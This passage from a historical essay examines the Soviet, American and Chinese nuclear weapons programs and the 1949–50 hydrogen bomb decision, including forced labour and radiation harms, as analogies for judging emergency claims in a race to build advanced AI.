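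Historians disagree about why the German physicists got no further. Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew how to build a bomb and hid it. Peierls, his former assistant, thought Heisenberg was bad at arithmetic. Holloway mentions an intermediate view, that Heisenberg never wanted a bomb enough to work out what it would take. But according to Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, nobody in Germany was more concerned than Heisenberg that the Americans might get one first.

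The refugees' fear was reasonable on the evidence of 1939, but from 1942 on it was mistaken. The Allies took more than two years to find this out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to learn how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 the mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one. In Walzer's view, this discovery ended the scientists' supreme emergency.

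*Are you really in a race?* argues that the main effect of the mistake was to bring nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade. In its peak year the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American national income, which a peacetime government would have found hard to justify. The essay suggests that international control might have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. A decade is probably an overestimate, because physicists in several countries were already working on the same calculations and the British committee had shown that a bomb was feasible. But even a few years' delay would have been valuable, and better intelligence about Germany was the cheapest way to get it.

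### Why Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had come to Liverpool in 1939. His wife stayed in Poland and died in the Holocaust. When he first saw that a bomb was possible, he tried to put the idea out of his mind. In a passage quoted in *Leaving Manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), Rotblat says he decided to work on it after convincing himself that only the threat of retaliation with an Allied bomb could stop the Germans from using theirs. He never meant the Allies to drop it, even on Germany.

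In March 1944 Rotblat had what he calls, in *Rotblat Account*, "a disagreeable shock". He was living at Los Alamos with the family of James Chadwick, the head of the British team. According to The Independent's obituary of him, Rotblat overheard an American general say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat identified the general as Groves. His memory could be at fault after forty years, but Groves said much the same under oath in 1954, testifying that within about two weeks of taking charge he regarded Russia as the enemy and that he ran the project on that basis.

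Rotblat stayed for some more months because, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut. In late 1944 he learned that they had given up long before, and he resigned. The authorities let him go on condition that he not discuss his reasons with his colleagues.

In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) recalls that he had already asked some of the other scientists why they were staying. Most were curious to see whether the theory was right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. Fear of Germany had brought the scientists together, but by the time it lifted, the bomb was nearly finished and they had ordinary reasons to complete it that had nothing to do with a German bomb.

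Szilárd stayed too, but in July 1945 he circulated a petition that some seventy scientists signed. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. They also warned that if rival powers acquired such weapons without controls, the cities of each would be in constant danger of sudden annihilation.

### Flerov's letter

Before the United States entered the war, Szilárd urged physicists to stop publishing research on fission so that the Germans could not learn from it, and American journals gradually stopped printing it. This precaution against Germany alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, who was serving in the air force. He looked for the latest papers, found none, and inferred that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed one of its own. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books,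 writing about Holloway's work, thinks it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

Soviet intelligence already knew more than Flerov did. A spy in London, almost certainly the civil servant John Cairncross, had passed on the MAUD report in the autumn of 1941. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's police chief, suspected that the British had planted the document. Reports of German work on uranium reached Stalin by another route. On September 28, 1942, he signed the State Committee of Defence's order *On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, which required the Academy of Sciences to set up a laboratory and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible.

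An order of February 1943 created the laboratory, known as Laboratory No. 2. Its head, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, had been protecting ships from magnetic mines and doubted that he should leave that work for a weapon that might come too late for the war. When he saw the MAUD report, he wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Later the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb.

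Soviet leaders understood the importance of uranium research to their country's security, but only up to a point. *The Nuclear Factor in Soviet-American Relations at the Final Stage of World War II*, by the Russian historians Pikalova and Pikalov (2025), cites the decision to restart the research during the battle for Stalingrad as evidence of that understanding. But in May 1945, with Germany beaten, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin had known for years that his allies were trying to build an atomic bomb, and he had not treated it as an emergency.

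### The crash program

That changed after the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree of his war cabinet, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), that put Beria at the head of a Special Committee of nine men, two of them scientists. The committee got its own staff, budget and bank account. Nobody outside could interfere with its industrial directorate, or ask what it was doing, without permission from the war cabinet. Stalin also put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs and told the committee to exploit uranium in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries.

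Stalin gave no reasons in the decree. But in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, three Russians who worked on releasing the program's archives, write that the events of 1945 forced the leadership to take "emergency measures".

On the evening of January 25, 1946, Stalin received Kurchatov for about an hour, with Beria and the foreign minister, Molotov, present. Kurchatov (1946) wrote in *Notes on the discussion* that small-scale work was not worth the time and that he was to proceed "on a Russian scale". Stalin told him not to look for cheap methods or to polish the design. He said that scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived, and that even a country that had suffered so much could give several thousand people dachas and cars. Someone also questioned whom certain leading physicists were really working for.

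Money alone could not solve the Soviet program's uranium shortage, because too little had been mined. Kurchatov needed about 200 tonnes of the metal and had started with 700 grams of powder. The physicist Yuli Khariton, who soon became chief designer of the bomb, went to Germany in May 1945 and helped find 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first reactor. Most of the later supply came from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

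The next table lists estimates of the program's workforce. Several come from *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, in which the biologist and historian Zhores Medvedev describes the program's use of prisoners. Holloway gave others to the Nuclear Museum, and one was made at the time by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

| Date | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1944 | 500 in the whole Soviet uranium industry | Medvedev |
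| Early 1945 | 1,000 or fewer in the whole project | Holloway |
| 1948 | 45,000 prisoners, soldiers and other builders at the first plutonium plant | Medvedev |
| 1950 | 18,000 at the Central Asian uranium combine, 7,210 of them prisoners | Medvedev |
| 1950 | 330,000 to 460,000 in the program, including Eastern Europe | CIA |
| 1951 | More than 600,000, including 200,000 miners in Eastern Europe | Soviet official figures, from Holloway |

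The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and the United States had not lost cities to an invader as the Soviet Union had. The Soviet program employed more people mostly because it had to prospect for and mine uranium, while the Americans could buy ore from the Belgian Congo.

In June 1946 the Soviet government ordered Khariton's laboratory to have a plutonium bomb ready for testing by January 1, 1948. He and Kurchatov copied the American design because that was the quickest way. They still tested the bomb twenty months late, in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, partly because they had to shut down their first production reactor for a long time. American intelligence had found the program hard to follow, according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019). The CIA had thought 1953 the most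 probable date. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days of the test, which shocked Washington even though Kurchatov's team saw it as late.

### "The balance has been destroyed"

Many books on the period quote Stalin telling Kurchatov and the munitions chief, Boris Vannikov, in August 1945 that Hiroshima had shaken the world and that "the balance has been destroyed". If genuine, the remark would be the clearest Soviet statement of an emergency claim, but the evidence for it is thin. No known minutes contain it. It first appeared in print in 1970, seventeen years after Stalin died, in an article in a Soviet magazine about books. Some later writers place the remark at Stalin's dacha the day after the bombing, and others place it in the middle of the month.

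Stalin's conversation with the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, on August 8 is better documented. The diplomat George Kennan was present, and The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?* reproduces the American report of the meeting. Stalin took the bomb seriously and disclosed that Soviet scientists were working on the problem too. He is unlikely to have complained to Harriman about a lost balance, so the report can't be used to determine whether he did so to Kurchatov.

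People near Stalin often disagreed about what he said. At Potsdam on July 24, Truman told him that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary remembered him thanking Truman, and Stalin's interpreter remembered a nod. The remark about the balance is best read as a plausible paraphrase. It fits what Stalin did two weeks after Hiroshima and Holloway's judgment, in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, that Stalin saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union.

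According to Holloway, Stalin feared intimidation more than attack. Stalin thought the Americans would use their atomic monopoly to get their way in Europe and the Far East, so he decided to be more stubborn. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. He saw that the United States was demobilizing, and he expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years. *The Evolution of Stalin's Postwar Perception of External Threat* gives the fear of war a larger place in his thinking and notes that Churchill's speech at Fulton in March 1946 made him more suspicious. But the United States had only about nine bombs that summer, far too few to destroy a country the size of the Soviet Union.

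The Soviet claim fails Walzer's standard because the danger was not imminent. It was real, since the United States could burn Soviet cities and Moscow could not respond in kind, and some American officials wanted to exploit this. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, thought the bomb would put political pressure on the Soviet Union. But diplomatic pressure is far from conquest. A defender of Stalin could reply that the time left to act is what matters, since a bomb takes years to build. Advocates of an AI race make the same argument, and it is about as good in Stalin's case as in theirs.

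### What Beria's committee did with its powers

Goncharov and his co-authors call the project a major exploit of Soviet science and industry. They describe how the new weapons laboratory at Sarov got extra rations, foreign books, its own aircraft and permission to build without approved cost estimates, and how the town was removed from Soviet maps. Prisoners did much of the building.

Workers would not volunteer for the uranium mines of Central Asia, where donkeys carried the ore over mountain paths. In December 1944 Stalin handed the mines to Beria's police, and the labor shortage ended. According to Medvedev, the police sent in convicts with useful skills and Crimean Tatars whom Stalin had deported. Moldavian deportees gained the right to go home in 1948, but officials illegally kept them at the mines because they might talk about uranium. That year, nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war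 were mining uranium in Germany and Czechoslovakia.

Some prisoners were still not free after their release. The authorities at Sarov amnestied 2,292 prisoners in August 1948. That December the Interior Ministry ordered 2,000 freed workers sent to a special camp in the far north-east, because people who knew the laboratory's location were not allowed to go home. The scientists saw all this. Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin, recalled in 1989 that prisoners had worked at every site, and that a building his Moscow institute later used as a club had been a prison with machine-gun towers.

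Radiation harmed free workers as well. Dose records that Russian scientists published around 1990 show that workers at the plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals (Chelyabinsk-40, later Mayak) received an average of about 100 rem a year in the worst years. The plant's own limit was about 30 rem a year, and today's international limit for nuclear workers is an average of 2 rem a year. Doctors at the plant diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in well over a thousand people.

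The plant also poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river where villagers got their drinking water and watered their cattle. The usual estimate is that it released about 2.75 million curies between 1949 and 1956, most of it in 1950 and 1951. Some 28,000 people lived along the banks. The authorities moved about 7,500 of them, many only after years of exposure, and did not tell them why. Long-term studies of the villagers have found more cancers among those who received higher doses.

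The program's first full year coincided with a famine. After the drought of 1946 the state kept collecting grain, exported some of it and held on to its reserves, and the economist Michael Ellman estimates that between 1 and 1.5 million people died. In September 1946 the government removed more than 25 million people from the ration rolls, three months after it had set enhanced rations for Sarov. Grain policy caused the famine, and feeding a few thousand physicists well made little difference to it. But a government that could find dachas for scientists could also have found bread for Ukraine and Moldavia, and it chose to provide for the scientists first.

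Much of this did not require an emergency. Stalin's police had used forced labor on canals, mines and railways since the early 1930s, and there was no limit on prison labor to suspend when they began sending prisoners to work on the bomb. Beria's organization did, however, set aside its own dose limits and ignore the Moldavians' legal right to leave.

### What the Manhattan Project permitted

The Americans did have limits, and they broke some of them. Most people on the project did not know what they were making, and only a handful of members of Congress knew what the money was for. Truman learned the details only after Roosevelt's death made him president.

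Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients. They wanted to learn how fast the body gets rid of it so they could set safe limits for workers. A presidential advisory committee concluded in 1995 that, with one exception, the patients probably never consented, because apparently nobody had told them they were in an experiment with no medical benefit to them. The purpose was decent and the number small, but most of the injections took place after Germany had surrendered, and several after Japan had. In 1947 a commission official, seeking to protect the commission rather than the country, told colleagues not to release documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

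Reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and chemical plants dissolved the fuel to extract it. In the rush of 1945, operators let the fuel cool only briefly before dissolving it, so it gave off more radioactive iodine. Cows ate the iodine with the grass, and children drank it in milk. Hanford released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine-131 by the end of 1947, and the government did not disclose the scale until 1986. A federally funded study of about 3,400 people who had been children nearby found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, although many residents dispute the result. The iodine decays within weeks, whereas strontium and cesium remain in the mud of the Techa today.

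One release was deliberate. In December 1949, three months after the Soviet test, Hanford operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only sixteen days and sent several thousand curies of radioactive iodine over nearby towns in one night. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Stalin had built his bomb in answer to the American one, and it then became a reason to expose people in Washington State to radiation without telling them.

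The Soviet program did far more harm than the American one, both to prisoners and to the people downstream, so it would be wrong to treat the two as equal just because both have items on the list. But officials behaved similarly. In each country a small group secretly decided that other people would bear a risk, and the decision stayed hidden from anyone who might have objected until long after the original danger had passed.

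### How the Soviet scientists justified their work

Holloway found that moral doubts came later to the Soviet scientists than to the Americans. After Hiroshima, the Soviet scientists felt that the real responsibility lay with the people who had built and used the bomb first. Physicists could decline to join the program, and a few did, but publicly calling the work wrong would have been dangerous.

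Khariton recalled that the successful 1949 test brought relief and even happiness, because nobody could now use such a weapon against the Soviet Union with impunity. He felt this way even though he had strong reasons to distrust the state he served. Lenin's government had exiled his father, his mother lived in Jerusalem, and a police official once cheerfully told him how many letters denouncing him had come in.

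Andrei Sakharov turned down the atomic project more than once before he joined the work on the hydrogen bomb in 1948. He later said that he had regarded himself as a soldier in a new scientific war and had believed the work necessary "as a means of achieving a balance in the world" (quoted in Weapons and Warfare). By then he was the Soviet government's best-known critic and had won the Nobel Peace Prize, but he still did not renounce that work. According to Holloway, Sakharov's memoirs give two reasons: the Soviet Union needed a deterrent, and the world is safer when more than one country has the bomb.

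Sakharov wanted a Soviet bomb to deter America from using its own, just as Rotblat had wanted an Allied bomb to deter Germany. Rotblat's argument no longer applied once he learned that Germany had no bomb. That could not happen to Sakharov's argument, because the United States had bombs and kept building more.

Sakharov's claim about the safety of the world goes further because someone on the American side could accept it too, as Klaus Fuchs presumably did. It therefore meets the demand of lesser-evil reasoning for a justification that does not depend on which side one is on. It is hard to say whether the claim is true. No country has used the bomb since the American monopoly ended in 1949, but none used it between Nagasaki and 1949 either. Stalin also did not want "balance" in Eastern Europe, where the Soviet bomb made it riskier for anyone to challenge his control.

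Stalin's scientists also had personal motives. They got dachas, and they knew what might happen to them if the bomb failed. According to one story, Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, and after it succeeded he gave the highest honors to the men he had listed for execution. Holloway doubts the list existed, but the scientists found the story believable. Sincere belief, privilege and fear all gave them reason to build the bomb, and Khariton himself would have found it hard to say how much each mattered.

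### Where the mirror holds

Both programs began with sincere fear. The refugees feared Hitler and the Soviet scientists feared an American monopoly, and each group had more than suspicion to support its fear. Both governments hid the work from their own citizens. Holloway finds it striking that Moscow and Washington did not discuss the substance of the matter between Hiroshima and June 1946, when talks opened at the United Nations and the American Baruch Plan for international control came up. By Kant's reasoning, neither could complain much about the other's arming while making so little effort to get an assurance from its rival.

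Secrecy also failed for both, because it kept the public ignorant but did not keep out the rival's spies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, including a study by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord concludes from the Soviet penetration of Los Alamos that even very strict security would not stop the key ideas of an AI program from leaking. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end. If he is right, a government that cut its safety tests to gain a lead could lose the lead and still have an unsafe system.

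The largest difference is that in August 1945 the United States had built the bomb and dropped it on two cities, so Stalin knew that the weapon worked and that an American president would use it. Nobody has built superintelligence, and neither government has evidence that strong about the other. In this respect the present resembles 1939 more than 1945. An American who fears a secret Chinese sprint is in Szilárd's position, and the first lesson that *Are you really in a race?* draws from Szilárd is to make sure that there is a race.

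The Soviet bomb also restored a kind of balance, because a country needs only a few bombs to do great damage to an attacker. Coming second in AI may help less. If the leader could disarm its rivals, as the theory of decisive advantage holds, the runner-up's program would not protect it. The scientists' argument from balance works best if the leader could not do this, but then the emergency would be less grave and a race less urgent.

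The two regimes were also very different, which affects how much weight their fears deserve. Stalin had deported whole peoples, so Americans had reason to worry about a Soviet bomb. Yet the Soviet Union had lost some 26 or 27 million people to an invader, and its citizens had as strong an interest as anyone in never being defenceless again. Stalin's crimes did not cancel that interest, but they made it likely that he would misuse whatever powers the emergency gave him.

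Hatz lists other differences that critics of the analogy stress. AI is used across the economy, while the bomb has one use. Experts disagree about the risks of AI, and software is harder for outsiders to detect. Most important for emergency claims, private companies do much of the work on AI. Groves and Beria could each stop or redirect a program with an order. An American president claiming an AI emergency would have to act through firms that have customers, shareholders and their own reasons to encourage the claim. However, a modern Rotblat could resign from a company and tell the newspapers why.

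Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite the differences. She argues that they sometimes add to its value, because finding that a nuclear policy is unlikely to work for AI is itself a lesson. The Soviet program shows that a government can make the emergency argument out of real fear of a country that sees itself as purely defensive, though it cannot show what China will do about American AI.

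### China's decision

On January 15, 1955, Mao Zedong met with other Chinese leaders and two scientists, who had brought a piece of uranium ore and a Geiger counter. The leaders decided to build a nuclear weapon. The United States had threatened China with nuclear attack several times. Truman had said in November 1950 that he was considering using the bomb in Korea, where Chinese troops were fighting. Eisenhower's administration had hinted in 1953 that it might use the bomb. After China began shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan in the autumn of 1954, American commanders had recommended preparing for nuclear strikes.

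The most famous threat came in March 1955, when Eisenhower said he saw no reason why the United States should not use small nuclear weapons on military targets just as it would use a bullet. His remark cannot have caused China's decision two months earlier, though it must have strengthened Mao's resolve. Moscow was also offering help with nuclear research that January, so China had an opportunity as well as a motive. In 1956 Mao told his colleagues that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied, which was close to Stalin's reasoning ten years earlier.

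China kept the program going through the famine of 1959 to 1961, in which tens of millions died. Its foreign minister, Chen Yi, reportedly said that the Chinese should have the bomb even if they had to pawn their trousers. By 1963 American officials were alarmed enough to think about stopping China by force. Harriman, now negotiating a test ban in Moscow, sounded out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese program, but Khrushchev was not interested. China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964. The same day, the Chinese government said that American nuclear threats had compelled it to act, and promised never to use the weapon first.

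## What the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap show

The Chinese government blamed American threats for its bomb. A government that wants to race usually claims the opposite, that its rival will continue its program regardless and that its own restraint would achieve nothing. An emergency claim and the program it justifies cause the rival's program if the rival would not otherwise have had one, and speed it up if the rival would have built the same thing later. They have no effect on it if the rival would have moved at the same pace anyway, and in that case a country that holds back falls behind.

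Historians can partly test these possibilities by studying the American decisions during the Cold War to build the hydrogen bomb and to rush long-range missiles into service.

### The advice of October 1949

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei, mainly those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. American physicists called this weapon the Super and had worked on its theory since 1942 without giving it high priority. The first Soviet atomic test gave the work new urgency. On October 5, 1949, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission told his fellow commissioners that it was time for a "quantum jump", according to a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out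 program.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, reported on October 30. None of the eight members present endorsed the program. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once engineers solved ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding deuterium, which was cheap. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would take the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had.

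These men did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report they asked for studies of how to produce more fissionable material and for a greater effort to adapt atomic weapons to the battlefield.

They disagreed about how firmly the United States should commit to not building the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex recommending that nobody ever build a Super, which might become "a weapon of genocide". They did not think the Soviet danger justified building one. An American program would not deter the Russians from starting their own, they wrote, and if the Russians ever used a Super, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They hoped the United States could set an example by holding back.

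Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote a separate annex in stronger moral language, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the president to issue an American declaration and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. If somebody cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

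### "Can the Russians do it?"

Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* sets out the case for building the bomb. Advocates held that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was only a matter of time, and that if the United States gave up its own, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power and at worst be surrendering. They also denied that developing this weapon was morally different from developing any other. The Soviet atomic test made their case persuasive because it ended the monopoly that many Americans had relied on to offset the larger Communist armies. The test surprised most officials, although York notes that most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, and they took four years and six weeks.

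The commissioners split three to two against the program. They conceded in their memorandum, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not finally settle the question. President Truman referred the question to a committee of three: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not.

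On January 31, 1950, the three men met Truman for seven minutes. Bundy quotes an account by Acheson's assistant in which Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", everyone nodded, and Truman replied that in that case there was no choice. That day he announced that he had told the commission to continue its work on the hydrogen bomb, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Truman asked what the Russians could do, which is much easier to answer than what they were doing or would do if he held back. Almost any industrial power with good physicists could have built a hydrogen bomb eventually. An emergency claim that rests only on a rival's ability can be made indefinitely, because the rival is unlikely ever to lose that ability.

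Klaus Fuchs, who had spied at Los Alamos, had confessed four days before the meeting. If he had given Moscow the secret of the hydrogen bomb, the United States might already have been behind. Bundy thinks news of the confession came too late to affect the January decision, but *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) argues that it influenced the order in March.

He could not have given away a working design, because nobody had one. Hirsch and Mathews obtained a secret history written in 1952 by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Within months of Truman's decision, calculations showed that the Super needed far more tritium than its advocates had assumed. Tritium is a rare form of hydrogen that the Americans had to make in reactors, and the reactor time needed to make one kilogram could have produced about seventy kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen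 atomic bombs. Even if the fuel ignited, heat would probably escape faster than the reaction replaced it. Early in 1951, Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller came up with the design that worked, which uses the radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel.

### What the Soviet physicists were already doing

German Goncharov, one of the Russians who described the release of the Soviet program's archives, had worked on the hydrogen bomb. His *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* shows that Soviet research began more than four years before Truman's decision. The physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested the idea to Kurchatov in September 1945. Kurchatov already had intelligence reports about American work on the bomb, and Goncharov credits those reports with prompting the first Soviet inquiry. A small group under Yakov Zel'dovich began theoretical work in June 1946.

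In March 1948 Fuchs handed a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of the Super. Stalin, Molotov and Beria received a translation in April and took it as direct evidence that the Americans might be making major advances, though the American work was still theoretical and not a high priority. In June the Soviet government ordered a feasibility study and set up a second group under Igor Tamm, which included Sakharov, then 27. By the autumn Sakharov had thought of a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and deuterium, which his colleagues called the Layer Cake.

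The 1948 order required the physicists to check whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, but not to build one. A conference in June 1949 recommended further steps. According to Goncharov, Beria made no new administrative decisions about these recommendations until January 31, 1950, the day of Truman's announcement. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* reports that Beria's Special Committee took up the subject within four days. On February 26 the government ordered work on two designs, the Layer Cake and a Soviet version of the Super. Tamm and Sakharov moved to the secret laboratory at Sarov that spring, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb*.

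Bundy, who had no access to Soviet records in 1982, supposed that Moscow had decided at about the same time as Washington or earlier. Goncharov's dates make that unlikely and suggest that Truman's announcement set off the Soviet order. But the Soviet Union might still have built a hydrogen bomb without the announcement. Until August 1949 the laboratory's first task was the atomic bomb, and by December, before Truman's announcement, it was recruiting more theorists for hydrogen bomb work. The February order specified a power of one megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT), a maximum weight and a series of deadlines. Officials could hardly have worked out these details in four weeks unless they had already been thinking about such a bomb.

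### Sakharov's judgment

Sakharov believed that American restraint would have achieved nothing. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes him as saying that Moscow would have seen any American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb, temporary or permanent, as either "a clever feint" or a sign of stupidity. In both cases, he said, Moscow would have responded by avoiding the trap and taking advantage of the mistake. He thought American academics had been unfair to Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, although he disagreed with Teller about much else.

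Sakharov's testimony is valuable because he knew the program from the inside and had no wish to flatter Stalin's government. But he was a young physicist with no part in the decision. His judgment also makes his own work easier to defend, because if Stalin would have gone ahead anyway, the Americans and Sakharov were only keeping pace with each other.

A later episode gives Sakharov's judgment some support. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stock. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet government assumed that the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning these weapons and built the largest biological weapons program in history. Soviet leaders evidently mistook a real renunciation for a trick, much as Sakharov said they would have in 1950.

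A country can develop germ weapons in an ordinary-looking laboratory, however, so neither side could easily check the other. But a country couldn't be sure that a new type of hydrogen bomb worked without setting one off. Sakharov was describing how Stalin would have read an American promise, whereas Fermi and Rabi had proposed a mutual pledge that each side could monitor by looking for tests. His remark is strong evidence against the majority's hope that Moscow would follow a good example, but it has much less bearing on the Fermi-Rabi plan.

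### If Truman had taken the advice

These were the main tests:

| Date | Country and test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States, Mike | 10 megatons | Two-stage, with liquid fuel; too bulky to use as a weapon |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union, Layer Cake | 0.4 megatons | Single-stage, in the form of a deliverable bomb |
| March 1, 1954 | United States, Bravo | 15 megatons | Two-stage, with solid fuel |
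| November 22, 1955 | Soviet Union, RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons, deliberately reduced | Two-stage, dropped from an aircraft |

Strauss concluded from the nine months between the American Mike test and the Soviet Layer Cake test that Truman had acted just in time. He argued that if the United States had waited for the Soviet test before starting, it might never have had time to catch up. But the Layer Cake was a different kind of weapon from Mike, and its design did not allow for unlimited size. It was almost thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to sakharov.space, but probably less powerful than King, a half-megaton pure fission bomb that the United States also tested in November 1952. The Soviet Union first tested a weapon comparable to Mike three years after the Mike test.

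York, who directed the American weapons laboratory at Livermore in the 1950s, used these dates to ask what would have happened if the United States had not pursued the Super in 1950. In both of his alternative histories, the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and tests the Layer Cake in August 1953, as it actually did. The United States has meanwhile improved its fission bombs, as Oppenheimer's committee had advised, so it already has King.

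In the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested a true superbomb in November 1955, and the United States would have started a crash program after the Layer Cake test. At the pace of the real program, the American superbomb test would have come in April 1956, and York thinks better computers and further work on fusion could have moved it up to as early as September 1955. A gap of a few months either way would not have mattered much, because building a large stockpile from a prototype takes years and the United States had the greater production capacity.

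York thinks it more likely that the Soviet superbomb would have come only in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet physicists would have had no American test to spur them on. He also sees a chance, well below 50 percent, that Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have come to power before either country had the weapon and would have agreed to limit it.

Goncharov gives evidence for the delay that York could only guess at in the 1970s. A month after Mike, Beria ordered the leading physicists to marshal every effort. In November 1953, after the Layer Cake's success, the Soviet government ordered a more powerful single-stage bomb, but the work led nowhere. The size of the Bravo test then convinced the physicists that an effective method existed and that the Americans had found it. They had already given up the Soviet version of the Super and could see the limits of the Layer Cake, so they concluded that the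 answer had to be a two-stage bomb. They discovered compression by radiation in March and April 1954.

Still, York's estimate of a two- or three-year delay may be too high. Viktor Davidenko had been urging his colleagues at Sarov to consider two-stage bombs since 1952. Zel'dovich and Sakharov sketched one in January 1954, six weeks before Bravo, although they had not yet worked out how to use the radiation. They might have done so by themselves within a year or so.

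Some people suspected that the American tests also gave away technical secrets. Hirsch and Mathews argue that fallout from Mike would have shown Soviet chemists that something had compressed the fuel enormously. Bethe agreed, and thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to use the discovery. Goncharov, however, describes Soviet physicists inferring the answer from Bravo's success and the failure of their own alternatives. According to a story from Sarov, Soviet scientists gathered fresh snow after the Mike test to look for debris, but a chemist poured the sample down the drain by mistake.

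York's reconstruction makes a good case that the United States would have lost little security by holding back alone. York assumes Stalin would have gone ahead anyway, so the reconstruction doesn't show that Stalin would have held back too. It also doesn't show that a president could have chosen this course. Bundy finds York persuasive on the technical question but not on the political one, because he thinks no president could have escaped severe damage if he had renounced the bomb and the Soviet Union had then appeared to get it first.

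### The test ban nobody proposed

Bundy believes Truman chose correctly between the two options his advisers gave him, which were to renounce the bomb unilaterally or to build it as fast as possible. He complains that nobody offered Truman a third option. The United States could have proposed to the Soviet Union that neither country test a thermonuclear device large enough for the other to detect in the atmosphere. Such an agreement would have needed no inspectors on Soviet territory, only the methods the United States had used in September 1949 to detect the Soviet atomic test. Both sides could have continued theoretical work. Bundy sees this proposal as a small step from the Fermi-Rabi annex.

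Several things kept the idea from Truman. He wanted to decide before a public debate began, so few people knew there was a decision to make. The advisory committee accepted an order to keep its advice secret, while the bomb's supporters lobbied the Pentagon and Congress. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all worked on what became the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union's rejection of it had made them wary of proposing anything that looked softer. Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that a less binding plan would provoke too much dissent to win approval in time.

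A ban of this kind could work only before the first test. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, recognized this in early 1952 and asked Acheson to postpone the Mike test. Acheson thought the program had too much momentum to stop.

Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. The Soviet government might have refused, or agreed and secretly prepared to test. The line between permitted and forbidden explosions would also have been hard to draw, because the United States was planning to use a little fusion fuel to make its ordinary atomic bombs more efficient, and Fermi and Rabi's own committee supported that work. But judging by York's worst case, a violation would have given the Soviet Union a few months' lead, too little time to build an arsenal before the Americans caught up. A president who knew this could have offered a ban without making the country's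 security depend on Stalin's good faith.

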